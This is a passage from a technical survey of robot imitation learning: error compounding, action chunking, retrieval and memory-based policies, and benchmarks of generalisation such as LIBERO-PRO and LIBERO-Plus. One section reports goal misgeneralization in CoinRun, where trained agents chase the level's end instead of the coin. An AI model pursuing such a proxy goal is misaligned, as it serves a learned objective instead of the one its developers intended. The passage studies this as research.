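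In October 2026, Zhou and colleagues proposed a different explanation, that a minority of examples with large errors dominates training and the rest may remain poorly fitted. Under squared error, an example's influence on training is proportional to its error. The team measured the errors of trained policies on robot demonstrations and found that very large errors were more common than a normal distribution would predict. Errors also varied between situations, such as reaching towards a hole and inserting something into it.

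Flow training reduces this imbalance when the noise is low. The network receives the partly noisy action x = ta + (1 − t)ε, where a is the demonstrated action and ε is the noise, and must predict a − ε. Even the crude prediction x/t is off by only ε/t, however unusual a is. At t = 0.9, this error is about 1.1 times the noise.

The same reasoning seems to apply to the second step of the minimal iterative policy. Dividing its input 0.9a + 0.1z by 0.9 gives the demonstrated action plus z/9, so an unusual action again causes no unusually large error. A policy trained with noise alone wouldn't have this benefit, because its noise input contains no information about the action. This would fit its poor results on the hardest tasks.

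To test their explanation, Zhou and colleagues changed only the loss of a regression policy. The network also predicts how large its error is likely to be in each situation, and the loss gives less weight to errors that are large relative to this prediction. The weight is

w = (c + 1) / (c + s),

where s is the average squared error divided by the square of the predicted size, and c sets how quickly the weight falls. With c = 1, an error equal to the predicted size has a weight of 1. An error three times as large has s = 9 and a weight of 0.2, so its pull is 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 times that of the smaller error. Under squared error, it would be three times as strong.

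The resulting policy predicts its action in one pass, without noise or refinement. On nine Robomimic tasks with a convolutional network, it averaged 86%, compared with 85% for a diffusion policy and 72% for ordinary regression. With a transformer, it averaged 83%, compared with 84% for the diffusion policy and 75% for regression. On a harder benchmark with a humanoid robot, where the part of the network that produces actions started from random parameters, it succeeded in 33.5% of runs, compared with 14.0% for flow and 5.8% for ordinary regression.

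Noise and refinement are therefore not the only way to close the gap. Pan and colleagues got mixed results from a simpler change of loss, to absolute error, which also limits the influence of large errors. Absolute error raised regression's average on Tool-Hang from 37% to 65% with one transformer but lowered it slightly with the convolutional network. On LIBERO's long tasks, success fell from 78.0% to 62.4%.

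## Combining stored examples with a network at the edge of the data

Unlike a classifier's mistakes, a policy's mistakes change the inputs it receives next. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, point out that this breaks the standard supervised learning assumption that training and test inputs come from the same distribution. Errors can compound until even a run that started well inside the training data reaches its edge, where the policy's actions determine whether the run returns.

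### How mistakes accumulate over a task

Suppose a policy chooses a different action from the demonstrator with probability ε, averaged over the states the demonstrator visits, and each step of the task costs between 0 and 1. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give Ross and Bagnell's bound as

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε,

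where J(π) and J(π*) are the expected total costs of the policy and the demonstrator, and T is the number of steps. With a 1% error rate and 100 steps, the policy would make one mistake per run on average if it stayed on the demonstrator's path. The bound on the extra cost is 100² × 0.01 = 100.

A run of 100 steps has a maximum total cost of 100, so the bound rules nothing out at this length. A policy reaches that maximum if it always errs on the first step and never recovers. Its average error rate on the demonstrator's path is still only 1% if it makes no other errors there. Errors spread evenly over the task do less damage. The third column below assumes a 1% chance of error at each step and the full cost at every step from the first error onwards.

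| Steps | Expected mistakes on the demonstrator's path | Expected cost with even errors and no recovery | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 11 | 25 |
| 100 | 1 | 37 | 100 |

The cost grows much more slowly if mistakes are easy to undo. Suppose the policy has an error rate of ε on the states it visits, and a single mistake adds at most u to the total cost when the demonstrator takes over afterwards. Ross and colleagues show that the extra cost is then at most uTε. With u = 5, this bound is 5 for the 100-step task.

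DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) aims to train a policy that has a low error rate on the states it reaches itself. After each run of the current policy, the demonstrator gives the correct action for the states it reached. These examples are added to the training set, and the policy is trained again. This extends the data to where the policy drifts, but the demonstrator has to remain available during training.

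### Exponential growth with continuous actions

The quadratic bound counts each action as either right or wrong. That suits a language model choosing a token, but a predicted reach of 22.01 cm does not exactly match a demonstrated reach of 22 cm, so a robot policy would count as wrong at almost every step. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, measure how far the robot strays when its errors on the demonstrations are small. They prove that on some tasks this deviation grows exponentially with task length.

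The result holds even for stable systems, in which the effect of a disturbance fades exponentially on its own. It applies to every method that learns only from demonstrations and produces a smooth policy that depends only on the current state and is either deterministic or has the same randomness in every state. With discrete actions, according to earlier work cited by Simchowitz and colleagues, the error grows at most polynomially with task length, and training with cross-entropy can sometimes remove this dependence.

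The proof uses two possible systems, each with its own expert. Each expert's corrections stabilise its own system but destabilise the other, and the demonstrations aren't enough to tell which system the robot is in. Sending no corrections would be safe in both but would imitate the expert badly.

A simpler example shows how a learned correction can do harm. Let x be the hand's distance from the demonstrated path, and suppose that without any correction x shrinks to 0.9x at each step. If every demonstration stays exactly on the path, the data don't determine how the policy should respond when x isn't zero. Suppose the network adds 0.2x, a small push away from the path. The distance then grows by a factor of 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1 per step, and a deviation of 1 mm becomes 9.4 m after 96 steps.

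### How action chunks limit the growth

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that action chunks can prevent this growth if the system is stable by itself. In the example, suppose the policy predicts a whole chunk as if its correction were working and x were shrinking by 30% per step. The pushes in the chunk are then 0.2x, 0.14x, 0.098x and so on, where x is the deviation at the start of the chunk. They fade while the system's own stability keeps reducing the deviation. After a chunk of n steps, the deviation is 2 × 0.9ⁿ − 0.7ⁿ times its starting value.

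| Steps carried out per chunk | Factor per chunk | A 1 mm deviation after 96 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 9.4 m |
| 4 | 1.07 | 5.3 mm |
| 8 | 0.80 | 0.07 mm |
| 16 | 0.37 | 0.002 mm |

In the theorem, the total squared deviation from the expert is at most a constant times the policy's squared error on the expert's demonstrations, however long the task is. The chunks must exceed a minimum length, which grows only logarithmically with the constants that describe the system's stability and the policy's sensitivity. The theorem applies only if the robot executes the whole chunk before predicting again, so it doesn't cover a policy that predicts 16 actions but executes just one of them.

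Zhang and colleagues tested this on Tool-Hang with 100 demonstrations and measured states. Executing slightly longer chunks of actions greatly improved success, while the number of actions the network learned to predict had only a small effect. Because the measured states are complete, longer chunks can't be helping by making up for missing information.

The theorem doesn't apply to a system that is unstable on its own, such as a robot that has to balance. A robot arm usually meets the stability condition if the policy commands positions and a fast low-level controller moves the hand to them. For unstable systems, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that no method that learns from the expert's demonstrations alone can avoid exponential growth in the worst case. Both of their negative results concern the hardest problems in a family. They also prove that ordinary behaviour cloning works if the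 demonstrations are spread out enough.

To spread out the training examples, Zhang and colleagues add random noise to the expert's commands as the robot carries them out, but record the commands without the noise. The data then include the expert's corrections to small deviations. They also keep some demonstrations without noise, because using only noisy demonstrations would shift the recorded paths away from the ones the policy should follow. In two simulated locomotion tasks, this method did about as well as, or better than, methods that adapt the data to the learned policy.

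The noise has to be about as large as the policy's errors to cover the states it will reach. Wang and Kantor (2026), in *Policy-Calibrated DAgger*, estimate how large the noise should be from how far a diffusion policy's actions stray from recorded ones. In simulated reaching tasks with narrow passages, this estimate worked as well as the best of several noise levels they tried.

### Four responses to an unfamiliar observation

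A policy needs a way to respond beyond the edge of its data, because more data moves that edge but doesn't remove it. Four simple options are to copy the nearest stored action, average several nearby ones, use the network's output or stop.

| Response | What it gains | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the nearest action | The demonstrator really took this action | It may not suit the new situation, and repeating it can trap the robot in a loop |
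| Average several actions | Quirks of single demonstrations cancel out | The average may be invalid, and it can't go beyond the stored range |
| Trust the network | The action can adapt to the new situation | The adjustment may be wrong, and often nothing limits its size |
| Stop | The robot makes no further wrong movements | The task stays unfinished, and stopping halfway can itself be dangerous |

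According to the theory above, copying has the advantage that it can't amplify small deviations, because the policy gives the same action throughout the region where one stored entry is nearest. The lower bound of Simchowitz and colleagues doesn't cover such a policy because the policy isn't smooth. Its actions jump where the nearest entry changes. But a policy that ignores small deviations can't correct them either, which matters if the system is unstable.

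*Difference-Aware Retrieval Policies for Imitation Learning* (Pfeifer, Pronovost and colleagues, 2026) compares copying, averaging and an ordinary behaviour-cloned network on four simulated robots that run or hop. Higher scores are better.

| Robot | Copy the nearest | Average several | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one leg) | 712 | 1,704 | 2,314 |
| Walker (two legs) | 419 | 1,485 | 2,658 |
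| Ant (four legs) | −306 | 847 | 2,376 |
| HalfCheetah (two legs) | −179 | 1,946 | 1,063 |

Copying was worst on all four. Averaging beat the network only on HalfCheetah, where the margins of error overlap slightly. In Pari and colleagues' door-opening experiment, by contrast, averaging stored actions worked better than a small network when parts of the cabinet were covered. Stability may explain part of the difference, since an arm can try again after a slightly wrong movement, while a hopping robot may already have fallen over.

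The value of stopping also depends on the system's stability. On a stable system that Simchowitz and colleagues designed to be hard to imitate, behaviour cloning with squared error built up large deviations. A diffusion policy did better, and one that executed chunks of four or eight actions did better still. Sending no commands at all caused larger errors at first, but they didn't accumulate, and it eventually beat every learned policy. A walking robot, by contrast, is likely to fall if it stops sending commands.

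### Choosing when to stop

A policy that stops on unfamiliar observations needs a threshold for what counts as unfamiliar. The Action Lookup Table of He and colleagues continues the stored demonstration whose embedding best matches that of the current observation. If the cosine similarity between the two embeddings falls below the threshold, the robot switches to a safe fallback instead of using the retrieved actions.

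He and colleagues tried two thresholds on the seven altered cup scenes described earlier. A threshold of 0.9 accepts embeddings up to about 26 degrees apart, and 0.75 accepts them up to about 41 degrees. They also tested an encoder that includes the arm's position.

| Encoder and threshold | Scenes with a warning | Scenes with a correct match and no warning |
|---|---|---|
| Images only, 0.9 | 7 | 0 |
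| Images only, 0.75 | 2 | 5 |
| Images and arm position, 0.9 | 5 | 2 |

None of the settings raised a warning on an unaltered scene. Changing the threshold doesn't change which entry is nearest, so the five scenes matched correctly at 0.75 still had the correct match at 0.9. At this stricter setting, five of the seven warnings therefore stopped the robot from using the right actions. He and colleagues count such a warning as a success because the scene was unusual, but it needlessly stops a robot that has to finish a task.

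Needless stops add up over a run just as mistakes do. If each decision independently has a 1% chance of a false warning, a run of 100 decisions has a 63% chance of at least one. A looser threshold avoids these stops but lets more wrong matches through. He and colleagues report that the threshold needed careful tuning.

The seven scenes also leave out the harder case where the table has no suitable action, because the cup never left its training position. If someone moves the cup from 30 to 45 cm in an otherwise familiar room, no stored reach is long enough, but the image may change too little to trigger a warning.

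### Memory-consistent networks

Instead of switching between responses at a threshold, a policy can shift gradually from a stored action to a network's output as the distance grows. Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2023), in *Memory-Consistent Neural Networks for Imitation Learning*, build this into the policy. They choose a small share of the training examples as "memories". For an observation x, the policy finds the nearest memory, at distance d with stored action a′, and returns

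f(x) = a′ e^(−λd) + L (1 − e^(−λd)) σ(g(x)).

Here g is the network, and σ squeezes its output into the range from −1 to 1. The decay rate λ sets how quickly the memory loses influence, and the scale L sets the largest action the network can produce. When λ = 0, the policy only copies from memory. As λ grows without limit, the policy becomes an ordinary network with a bounded output.

Suppose the stored action is 0.8, the network's output after squeezing is −0.5, and λ and L are both 1. At distance 0.1, the memory has a weight of e^(−0.1) = 0.905 and the network a weight of 0.095, so the action is 0.905 × 0.8 − 0.095 × 0.5 ≈ 0.68. At distance 3, the weights are 0.05 and 0.95, and the action is about −0.44.

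| Distance to the memory | Weight of the memory | Action | Range open to any network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 only |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.63 to 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.29 | 0.09 to 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.37 | −0.02 | −0.34 to 0.93 |
| 3 | 0.05 | −0.44 | −0.91 to 0.99 |

The last column shows that, close to a memory, no setting of the network's parameters can move the action far from the stored one. Far from every memory, the policy relies almost completely on the network, so it doesn't fall back on a demonstration when the situation is unfamiliar. The only protection there is the scale L, which prevents the unlimited straight-line growth of some networks but also prevents useful extrapolation. If L matches the range of the demonstrated reaches, the policy can't reach a cup at 45 cm any better than copying can.

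At intermediate distances, the blend can average two good actions into a bad one. If the memory holds a left detour round a pillar and the network has learned a right one, at some distance the robot drives straight at the pillar. Using a diffusion policy as the network doesn't prevent this, because the formula still averages the network's output with the stored action.

Sridhar and colleagues prove that the policy's expected total reward falls short of the expert's by at most

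min{ T, T² |A| L (1 − e^(−λD)) },

where |A| is the size of the action space and D is the largest distance from any possible state to its nearest memory. The factor T² comes from the same reasoning as the quadratic bound above. It makes the guarantee weak for long tasks. With T = 100 and |A|, L and λ all equal to 1, the second term is below 100 only if D is less than about 0.01, so every possible state would have to lie almost on top of a memory.

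The proof also assumes that the expert's own policy can be written in the same form, with the same memories, λ and L. The guarantee depends heavily on this assumption. When λ = 0, the policy copies the nearest memory, and the guaranteed gap is zero only because the expert is assumed to do the same.

The experiments provide better evidence. Sridhar and colleagues tested the method on ten tasks with three kinds of network, and it improved performance in every combination they tried. Eight of the tasks use a simulated robot hand, with either 25 human demonstrations or 5,000 demonstrations from a trained policy.

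- With 25 demonstrations of turning a pen in the hand, a simple network with memories scored 33% higher than the best competing method.
- On hammering a nail, also with 25 demonstrations, it scored 262, while the best competitor scored −11.
- In a driving simulator with 400 demonstrations, it scored 27% higher than the best competitor.
- In a simulated kitchen, where a plain diffusion policy already handled four objects in 99% of runs, memories raised this to 100%, and raised success with five objects from 2% to 8%.

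The baselines included copying the nearest action and Pari and colleagues' weighted average of nearby ones, so the gains don't come from stored actions alone. The experiments didn't measure how far the robot was from the stored examples when the policies began to differ, so the method may help mainly by making the network steadier between nearby examples rather than by improving its actions beyond them.

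The policy worked best with 10% to 20% of the training examples as memories. With more, its performance fell towards that of plain copying, even though adding memories can only tighten the guarantee. This is because the formula gives the network zero weight at a memory, where the distance is zero, so the network learns nothing from that example. If every example were a memory, the network would never be trained. Choosing the memories at random gave significantly worse results than using an algorithm that spreads them out over the data.

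### Difference-aware retrieval

Pfeifer and colleagues let the network decide how to use its neighbours. Their policy retrieves the k stored states nearest to the current state s. For each neighbour, the network receives the stored state sᵢ, the stored action aᵢ and the offset between the two states, and proposes an action for the current state. The policy averages these proposals:

â = (1/k) Σᵢ f(sᵢ, aᵢ, sᵢ − s).

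Training uses the ordinary behaviour-cloning loss on the average. Unlike a plain average of stored actions, this average can fall outside their range, because the network can adjust each action for the offset before the policy averages them.

If the cup from the three demonstrations is now at 38 cm, it is 8 cm beyond the nearest demonstration, at 30 cm, and 18 cm beyond the next, at 20 cm. A network that has learned to add 1.2 cm of reach for each extra centimetre predicts 35 + 9.6 = 44.6 cm from the first and 22 + 21.6 = 43.6 cm from the second. The robot reaches the average, 44.1 cm, whereas copying the nearest demonstration would give 35 cm.

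The position of 38 cm is new, but the offsets of 8 and 18 cm are similar to those in training, where the cups are 10 or 20 cm apart. This is the method's main advantage at the edge of the data. However, no training cup is beyond 30 cm, so the prediction relies on the assumption that moving outwards from there has the same effect as moving outwards from 10 or 20 cm. If the arm has to lean forward beyond 30 cm, that assumption fails.

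Pfeifer and colleagues looked for this advantage in six pairs of runs, across two tasks, in which ordinary cloning failed and their policy succeeded. In each pair, they found the step at which the rewards began to differ. The state at that step was always less likely than 99% of the training states, while the offsets to its neighbours were within the normal range. This fits their explanation, but six pairs chosen because their policy succeeded can't show how often it fails in similar states.

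The policy scored 3,546, 4,894, 4,383 and 5,515 on the four running and hopping robots, in the order of the table above. It beat copying, averaging and the ordinary network on all four. It also did better on manipulation tasks with measured states. The real robot used a diffusion policy, and the simulated robots used simpler networks.

| Task | Ordinary cloning | With neighbours and offsets |
|---|---|---|
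| Close a drawer | 54% | 85% |
| Close a microwave door | 29% | 45% |
| Turn off a stove | 28% | 43% |
| Stack two cubes | 47% | 72% |
| Thread a needle through a ring | 37% | 63% |
| Place a block on a square peg | 46% | 62% |
| Screw a leg into a table (real robot) | 44% | 92% |

With image embeddings instead of measured states, the gains rose to 31 percentage points on stacking, 38 on threading and 35 on the peg.

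Pfeifer and colleagues then removed or changed parts of the policy on the stacking task. Success fell considerably when they replaced the offsets with the current state, chose neighbours at random, or made the combination of proposals depend on their order. Leaving out the stored actions had a smaller effect. The policy therefore relies more on where the current state lies relative to familiar ones than on having a stored action to copy. The Bilinear Flow Policy described earlier uses differences between states in a similar way.

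Averaging the proposals may also help by smoothing the policy. Pfeifer and colleagues prove for a simpler version of their policy that averaging over neighbours suppresses rapid changes in the action from one state to the next, much as an explicit penalty on such changes would. Training an ordinary network with that penalty improved its scores on three of the four running and hopping robots but not on HalfCheetah, where it scored 702, so smoothness alone doesn't account for the full gain.

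### Adding demonstrations after training

The lookup table and the two hybrid policies all keep some training examples available while the robot runs, which also lets engineers add examples later. If a diffusion policy fails in a region its demonstrations didn't cover, engineers usually collect new demonstrations and retrain it. Mishra and Manchester instead combine the trained network with a closed-form policy built from the new demonstrations alone.

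At each denoising step, the closed-form policy adds the network's current estimate of the finished action to the new demonstrations as one more stored action, and takes its usual weighted average. The estimate must be paired with an observation to get a weight. Mishra and Manchester use the mean of the network's training observations, with a bandwidth based on how widely those observations were spread. They give the new demonstrations narrow bandwidths.

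With a single number as the observation, an entry at position μ with bandwidth h has a weight proportional to

exp(−(o − μ)² / 2h²) / h

at the start of denoising, when the noise is too strong for the actions to matter. Suppose a network learned from cups between 10 and 30 cm, so that its entry has a mean of 20 cm and a bandwidth of 10 cm. Someone adds one demonstration with the cup at 45 cm and a bandwidth of 2 cm.

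| Cup position | Weight of the new demonstration | Weight of the network |
|---|---|---|
| 24 cm | under 1% | over 99% |
| 38 cm | 5% | 95% |
| 40 cm | 62% | 38% |
| 44 cm | 99% | 1% |
| 55 cm | 1% | 99% |

The new demonstration dominates near 45 cm and leaves the network's behaviour elsewhere almost unchanged. The last row shows a side effect. With the cup at 55 cm, the network gets nearly all the weight because its bandwidth is wider, even though the new demonstration is much closer than anything the network learned from. The network therefore dominates again far from every stored example, as it does in a memory-consistent network.

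Mishra and Manchester tested the method on a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block. They trained a network on the demonstrations in which the block was on the left half of the screen and built a closed-form policy from those in which it was on the right. The network alone covered 36% of the target area and the closed-form policy alone covered 33%. The two combined covered 58% without retraining.

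The combination was clearly better than either part but worse than policies that used all the demonstrations. In other tests by Mishra and Manchester on the same task, a closed-form policy with the full dataset scored 80% and a network trained on it scored 90%. If the original demonstrations are available, putting everything into one table may therefore work better than patching the network. The patch is more useful when the original demonstrations are gone or the network is a large pretrained model whose training set is too big to search.

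Mishra and Manchester acknowledge that a single mean and spread is a crude summary of what a network has learned. If the cups in its training data stood only at 10–12 cm and 28–30 cm, the mean would be about 20 cm, and the network would get the most weight in the middle of a gap in that data.

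## Experiments changing the training set or the test conditions

A policy's action may match one in the training set because the network copied it, or because that action is right for the situation. Comparing the actions often can't show which explanation is correct, but changing which training examples are close to the test situation can. A policy that depends on an example should act differently when researchers remove that example, add a closer one, or move the test situation away from it. Some experiments change the training set and retrain the policy. Others keep the trained policy and change the test situation, which takes less compute but doesn't show which examples were responsible.

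### Training levels in video games

In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) built Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games in which a program generates the levels. They trained agents with reinforcement learning on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels and tested them on new ones. Agents trained on small sets did far better on those levels than on new ones. In some games, agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels before the difference disappeared.

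In many games, once the training set was large enough, adding more levels improved agents' performance on the training levels themselves. Agents that memorised each level separately should have done worse as levels were added, because every agent trained for 200 million steps, which is about 2 million steps per level with 100 levels and about 2,000 with 100,000. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the improvement to an implicit curriculum, in which practice on some levels helps with others.

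In another experiment, the agent always started on the same level and moved on to the next in a fixed order. Most agents became competent on the first several levels, but when Cobbe and colleagues shuffled the levels, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

Larger networks did better on new levels after training on only 500 levels, so a large network evidently doesn't have to memorise a small training set, at least when it learns from reward. In the toy experiment with points on a star, by contrast, a large network trained on few points copied them.

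### The coin at the end of the level

An agent can train on thousands of varied levels and still not learn which feature earns the reward. In CoinRun, one of the Procgen games, the agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then tested them with the coin placed at random. The agents generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They still got round the obstacles, so they had learned to play unfamiliar levels but not to look for the coin.

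A moderate success rate can be mistaken for partial success if there is no baseline to compare it with. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference could come from the standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

In the training levels, the coin, the end wall and the right-hand end always appeared together, so at least three features could explain the reward. Langosco and colleagues separated the wall from the right-hand end by letting the agent pass through the wall. The agent kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall. The critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, so the policy and the critic had learned different features from the same levels.

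The same problem arises when a nearest-neighbour policy measures distance. In a maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, the goal in training was always a yellow diagonal line. The test offered a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. Suppose the distance from the training goal is

d = w₁ × (difference in colour) + w₂ × (difference in shape),

where each difference is 0 or 1. The gem is then at distance w₂ and the red line at distance w₁. Any positive weights fit the training mazes perfectly, because the goal there always had the right colour and the right shape. The agent went to the gem in 89% of cases, as if colour had the larger weight.

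Changing the training levels changes which feature the agent uses. When just 2% of the levels had a randomly placed coin, agents went for the coin far more often. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), the agent learned to find coins anywhere in the level after training with them placed only in the rightmost 20%. But in a maze where cheese was the goal, Langosco and colleagues had to spread the cheese over a fairly large area before the agent stopped relying on the cheese's usual location.

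The 2% result is hard to explain by closer examples alone, because for most test levels the stored level with the most similar layout would still have its coin at the end. More likely, training on the few unusual levels made the network give the coin more weight when comparing situations.

### More environments, objects and demonstrations

*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) describes similar experiments with real robots, with more than 40,000 demonstrations and 15,000 test runs, mostly of pouring water and placing a computer mouse on its pad. The researchers separately varied the number of environments, objects and demonstrations used to train diffusion policies, and tested the policies only in new environments or with new objects. Testers scored each step of the task, and the researchers scaled the totals so that a perfect run scored 1.

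With 8 training objects, the policies scored above 0.8 on new objects in the same room, and with 32 they scored above 0.9. New environments were harder. In each case the remaining gap to a perfect score followed an approximate power law,

1 − S = βXᵅ,

where S is the score, X is the number of environments, objects or pairs of the two, and α is negative. For the mouse task, the researchers predict that a score of 0.99 would take 1,191 environment-object pairs. The policy trained on 32 pairs scored 0.933, so each doubling would have to remove about 30% of the remaining gap.

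Adding demonstrations of the same pairs soon stopped helping. Performance levelled off at 400 demonstrations for 8 pairs, 800 for 16 and 1,600 for 32, or 50 per pair. Spreading a fixed number of demonstrations over more environments also improved the scores, so the benefit of more environments didn't come from extra data. Policies for two further tasks were trained on 32 pairs with 50 demonstrations of each. In new environments, the towel-folding policy succeeded in 87.5% of runs and the charger-unplugging policy in 90%.

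A nearest-example account can explain why more demonstrations in one kitchen do little to improve performance in another. It is less able to explain why the policy succeeds in new environments, since 32 rooms can't include a close visual match for every other room. The policy must also learn which differences between rooms to ignore. Tests with networks of different sizes on the pouring task suggest that the image encoder learns this.

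| Part of the policy | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image encoder | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Network that produces actions | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

A larger encoder raised the score considerably, while a larger action network did not. The encoder also needed both pretraining and further training on the task. The policy scored 0.03 without pretraining, and 0.00 when the researchers kept the pretrained encoder fixed. The additional environments may therefore mostly improve the measure of distance and leave the actions much the same.

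### Shortcuts between datasets

Large robot datasets usually combine many smaller ones, each recorded by a different laboratory with its own cameras, furniture and tasks. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, argue that this structure leads policies to rely on irrelevant features. They examined 27 parts of Open X-Embodiment, a collection of over a million robot recordings. The images within each part varied far less than those in ordinary vision datasets, and the parts hardly overlapped.

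A policy can then recognise the source of an image from its background and infer the task without using the instruction. Three policies trained on this collection were instructed to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one part of it. They consistently picked up a Coke can instead, a task from another part.

Xing and colleagues measure how much an irrelevant factor v, such as the viewpoint, reveals about a relevant factor u, such as the target object. Their score is

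Ī(u, v) = 2I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v)),

where H is entropy, a measure of variety in bits, and I is the information the two factors share. For two equally large datasets with no viewpoints or objects in common, this becomes 4/(C + 4), where C adds up the entropies of both factors within each dataset. More variety within the datasets increases C and lowers the score.

Three simple cases show how much depends on the choice of score. They assume that every combination present in the data is equally common.

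| Training data | Shared information | Score |
|---|---|---|
| One object and one viewpoint per dataset | 1 bit | 1 |
| Four objects and four viewpoints per dataset | 1 bit | 0.33 |
| One viewpoint and one object per dataset, plus an object common to both | 0.5 bits | 0.4 |

Going from one object and viewpoint to four lowers the score, but the set of objects can still be predicted exactly from the viewpoint. Only the object common to the datasets reduces the shared information between viewpoint and object itself. The formula therefore supports increasing overlap between datasets more strongly than increasing variety within them.

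Xing and colleagues trained policies in simulation on two sets of object positions, each paired with its own range of viewpoints, then tested them with the pairings swapped. Making the viewpoints more varied or bringing the ranges closer together took policies from complete failure to some success. However, when the researchers increased the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 by giving each task its own, one policy's success fell to zero, because the viewpoint had become an even better clue to the task.

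A real-robot test gives the clearest causal evidence. Xing and colleagues fine-tuned π0 on one object seen from viewpoint A and another from viewpoint B. When they asked for the second object from viewpoint A, the robot moved towards the first. They then added demonstrations of a third object from both viewpoints. Separately, they generated artificial images of each original scene from the other viewpoint. People rated, from 0 to 1, how strongly the policy relied on the shortcut of choosing the object by viewpoint.

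| Training data | Reliance on the shortcut | Success on new pairings |
|---|---|---|
| Original two datasets | 0.6 | 20% |
| With a third object from both viewpoints | 0 | 75% |
| With artificial viewpoints | 0.15 | 55% |

The third object's demonstrations made the viewpoint less predictive of the task, and the policy then followed the instruction, even though none of these demonstrations showed how to fetch the second object from viewpoint A. As with the few random coins, the new examples changed what the policy treated as similar.

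### Changing a familiar benchmark

Collecting new robot data is slow, so many researchers change the test instead. They most often start from LIBERO, the simulated benchmark on which Grachev and colleagues tested their table of stored actions. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that LIBERO's test tasks are the same as its training tasks, apart from barely visible shifts in the objects' starting positions. LIBERO's training data are also dense. In *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?* (2026), a baseline policy succeeded in 96.7% of runs with all the data, 94.0% with half and still 84.9% with a quarter.

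Zhou and colleagues moved objects, changed the target or the required action, rephrased instructions, and altered the objects' appearance and the surroundings. Models that had succeeded in over 90% of runs almost always failed when objects were moved or the task was changed. The success rates of π0 and OpenVLA, an earlier vision-language-action model, fell to zero once an object had been moved more than 0.2 units in the simulator. π0.5 still succeeded in some runs at distances up to about 0.4 units.

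The way the policies failed is more informative than their failure rate. When the object was shifted slightly, the hand moved towards the object's old position. When the object was removed, the policy closed the gripper on the empty space where it usually stood. When a different object took its place, the policy grasped that one. These errors are expected if the policy recognises the scene and repeats the associated movement. If its outputs had simply become erratic, the hand would not be expected to return to the old position.

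The policies also made nearly the same movement when the instruction was a meaningless string of letters. This isn't surprising, because the scene alone often identifies the task in LIBERO. Grachev and colleagues' table succeeded in most runs without the instruction.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models under seven kinds of change. The table shows some of the success rates.

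| Model | Unchanged | Camera moved | Different arm start | Lighting | Background | Object layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 37.2% | 85.8% | 92.4% | 77.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera | 95.3% | 16.8% | 43.7% | 68.2% | 92.5% | 72.3% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 6.6% | 79.6% | 78.5% | 70.4% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 4.3% | 50.3% | 59.1% | 80.0% | 34.3% |

Some of the camera changes were large, with the camera up to twice as far away, so the drop in performance is partly due to the images being harder to interpret. OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA, performed better when it also had a wrist camera, whose close-up view doesn't depend on the other camera's position.

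Copying would explain the sensitivity to the arm's starting pose. LIBERO's actions are movements relative to the hand's current position. If the hand starts 5 cm further left and the policy repeats a stored movement, the hand also finishes 5 cm too far left. Compounding error could also produce these failures, because an unusual starting pose gives the policy an unfamiliar observation.

The layout tests both add objects and move the target, and Fei and colleagues also examined these changes separately. Several models lost little performance when extra objects appeared but much more when the target moved. They had learned to ignore irrelevant objects but not to adjust to the target's new position.

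OpenVLA-OFT consistently did worse under pairs of changes than it would have if the effects of each change were independent. For example, if one change alone leaves 80% of normal success and another leaves 60%, independent effects would leave 48%. Testing one change at a time can therefore overestimate how well a policy will cope in a new room, where many things differ at once.

Fei and colleagues then also changed the training set, fine-tuning OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful runs from varied versions of the tasks. This raised its overall score on their benchmark from 67.9% to 79.5%. Success rose from 55.6% to 92.8% when the camera was moved, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% when the arm started in a different position. Data from the changed conditions thus helped much more when the policy had to recognise a familiar task from a new angle than when it had to move differently.

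### The newest models

Scores on LIBERO-Plus have risen quickly. The original π0 scored 53.6% overall in 2025. In October 2026, a model in *RoboSeed* (2026) scored 80.0% without training on the changed tasks, compared with 96.8% on ordinary LIBERO. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% for its own model and 85.7% for π0.5. In November, a fairly small model in *CogACT2* (Liang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reached 94.6%. It was pretrained on 2.5 million robot recordings and on movements computed from still images, and none of this data was tailored to the benchmark.

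The model in *An Action Is Worth One Patch* (2026) scored 80.2% after training on the original data and 91.8% after training on changed versions of the tasks. The second score is higher partly because the training data was closer to the test, so the two scores are not equivalent measures of generalisation.

LIBERO-PRO remains much harder for trained policies, including π0.5. *OpenRUA* (2026) lists its success on three groups of tasks.

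| Group of tasks | Objects moved | Task changed |
|---|---|---|
| Object | 17% | 1% |
| Spatial | 20% | 1% |
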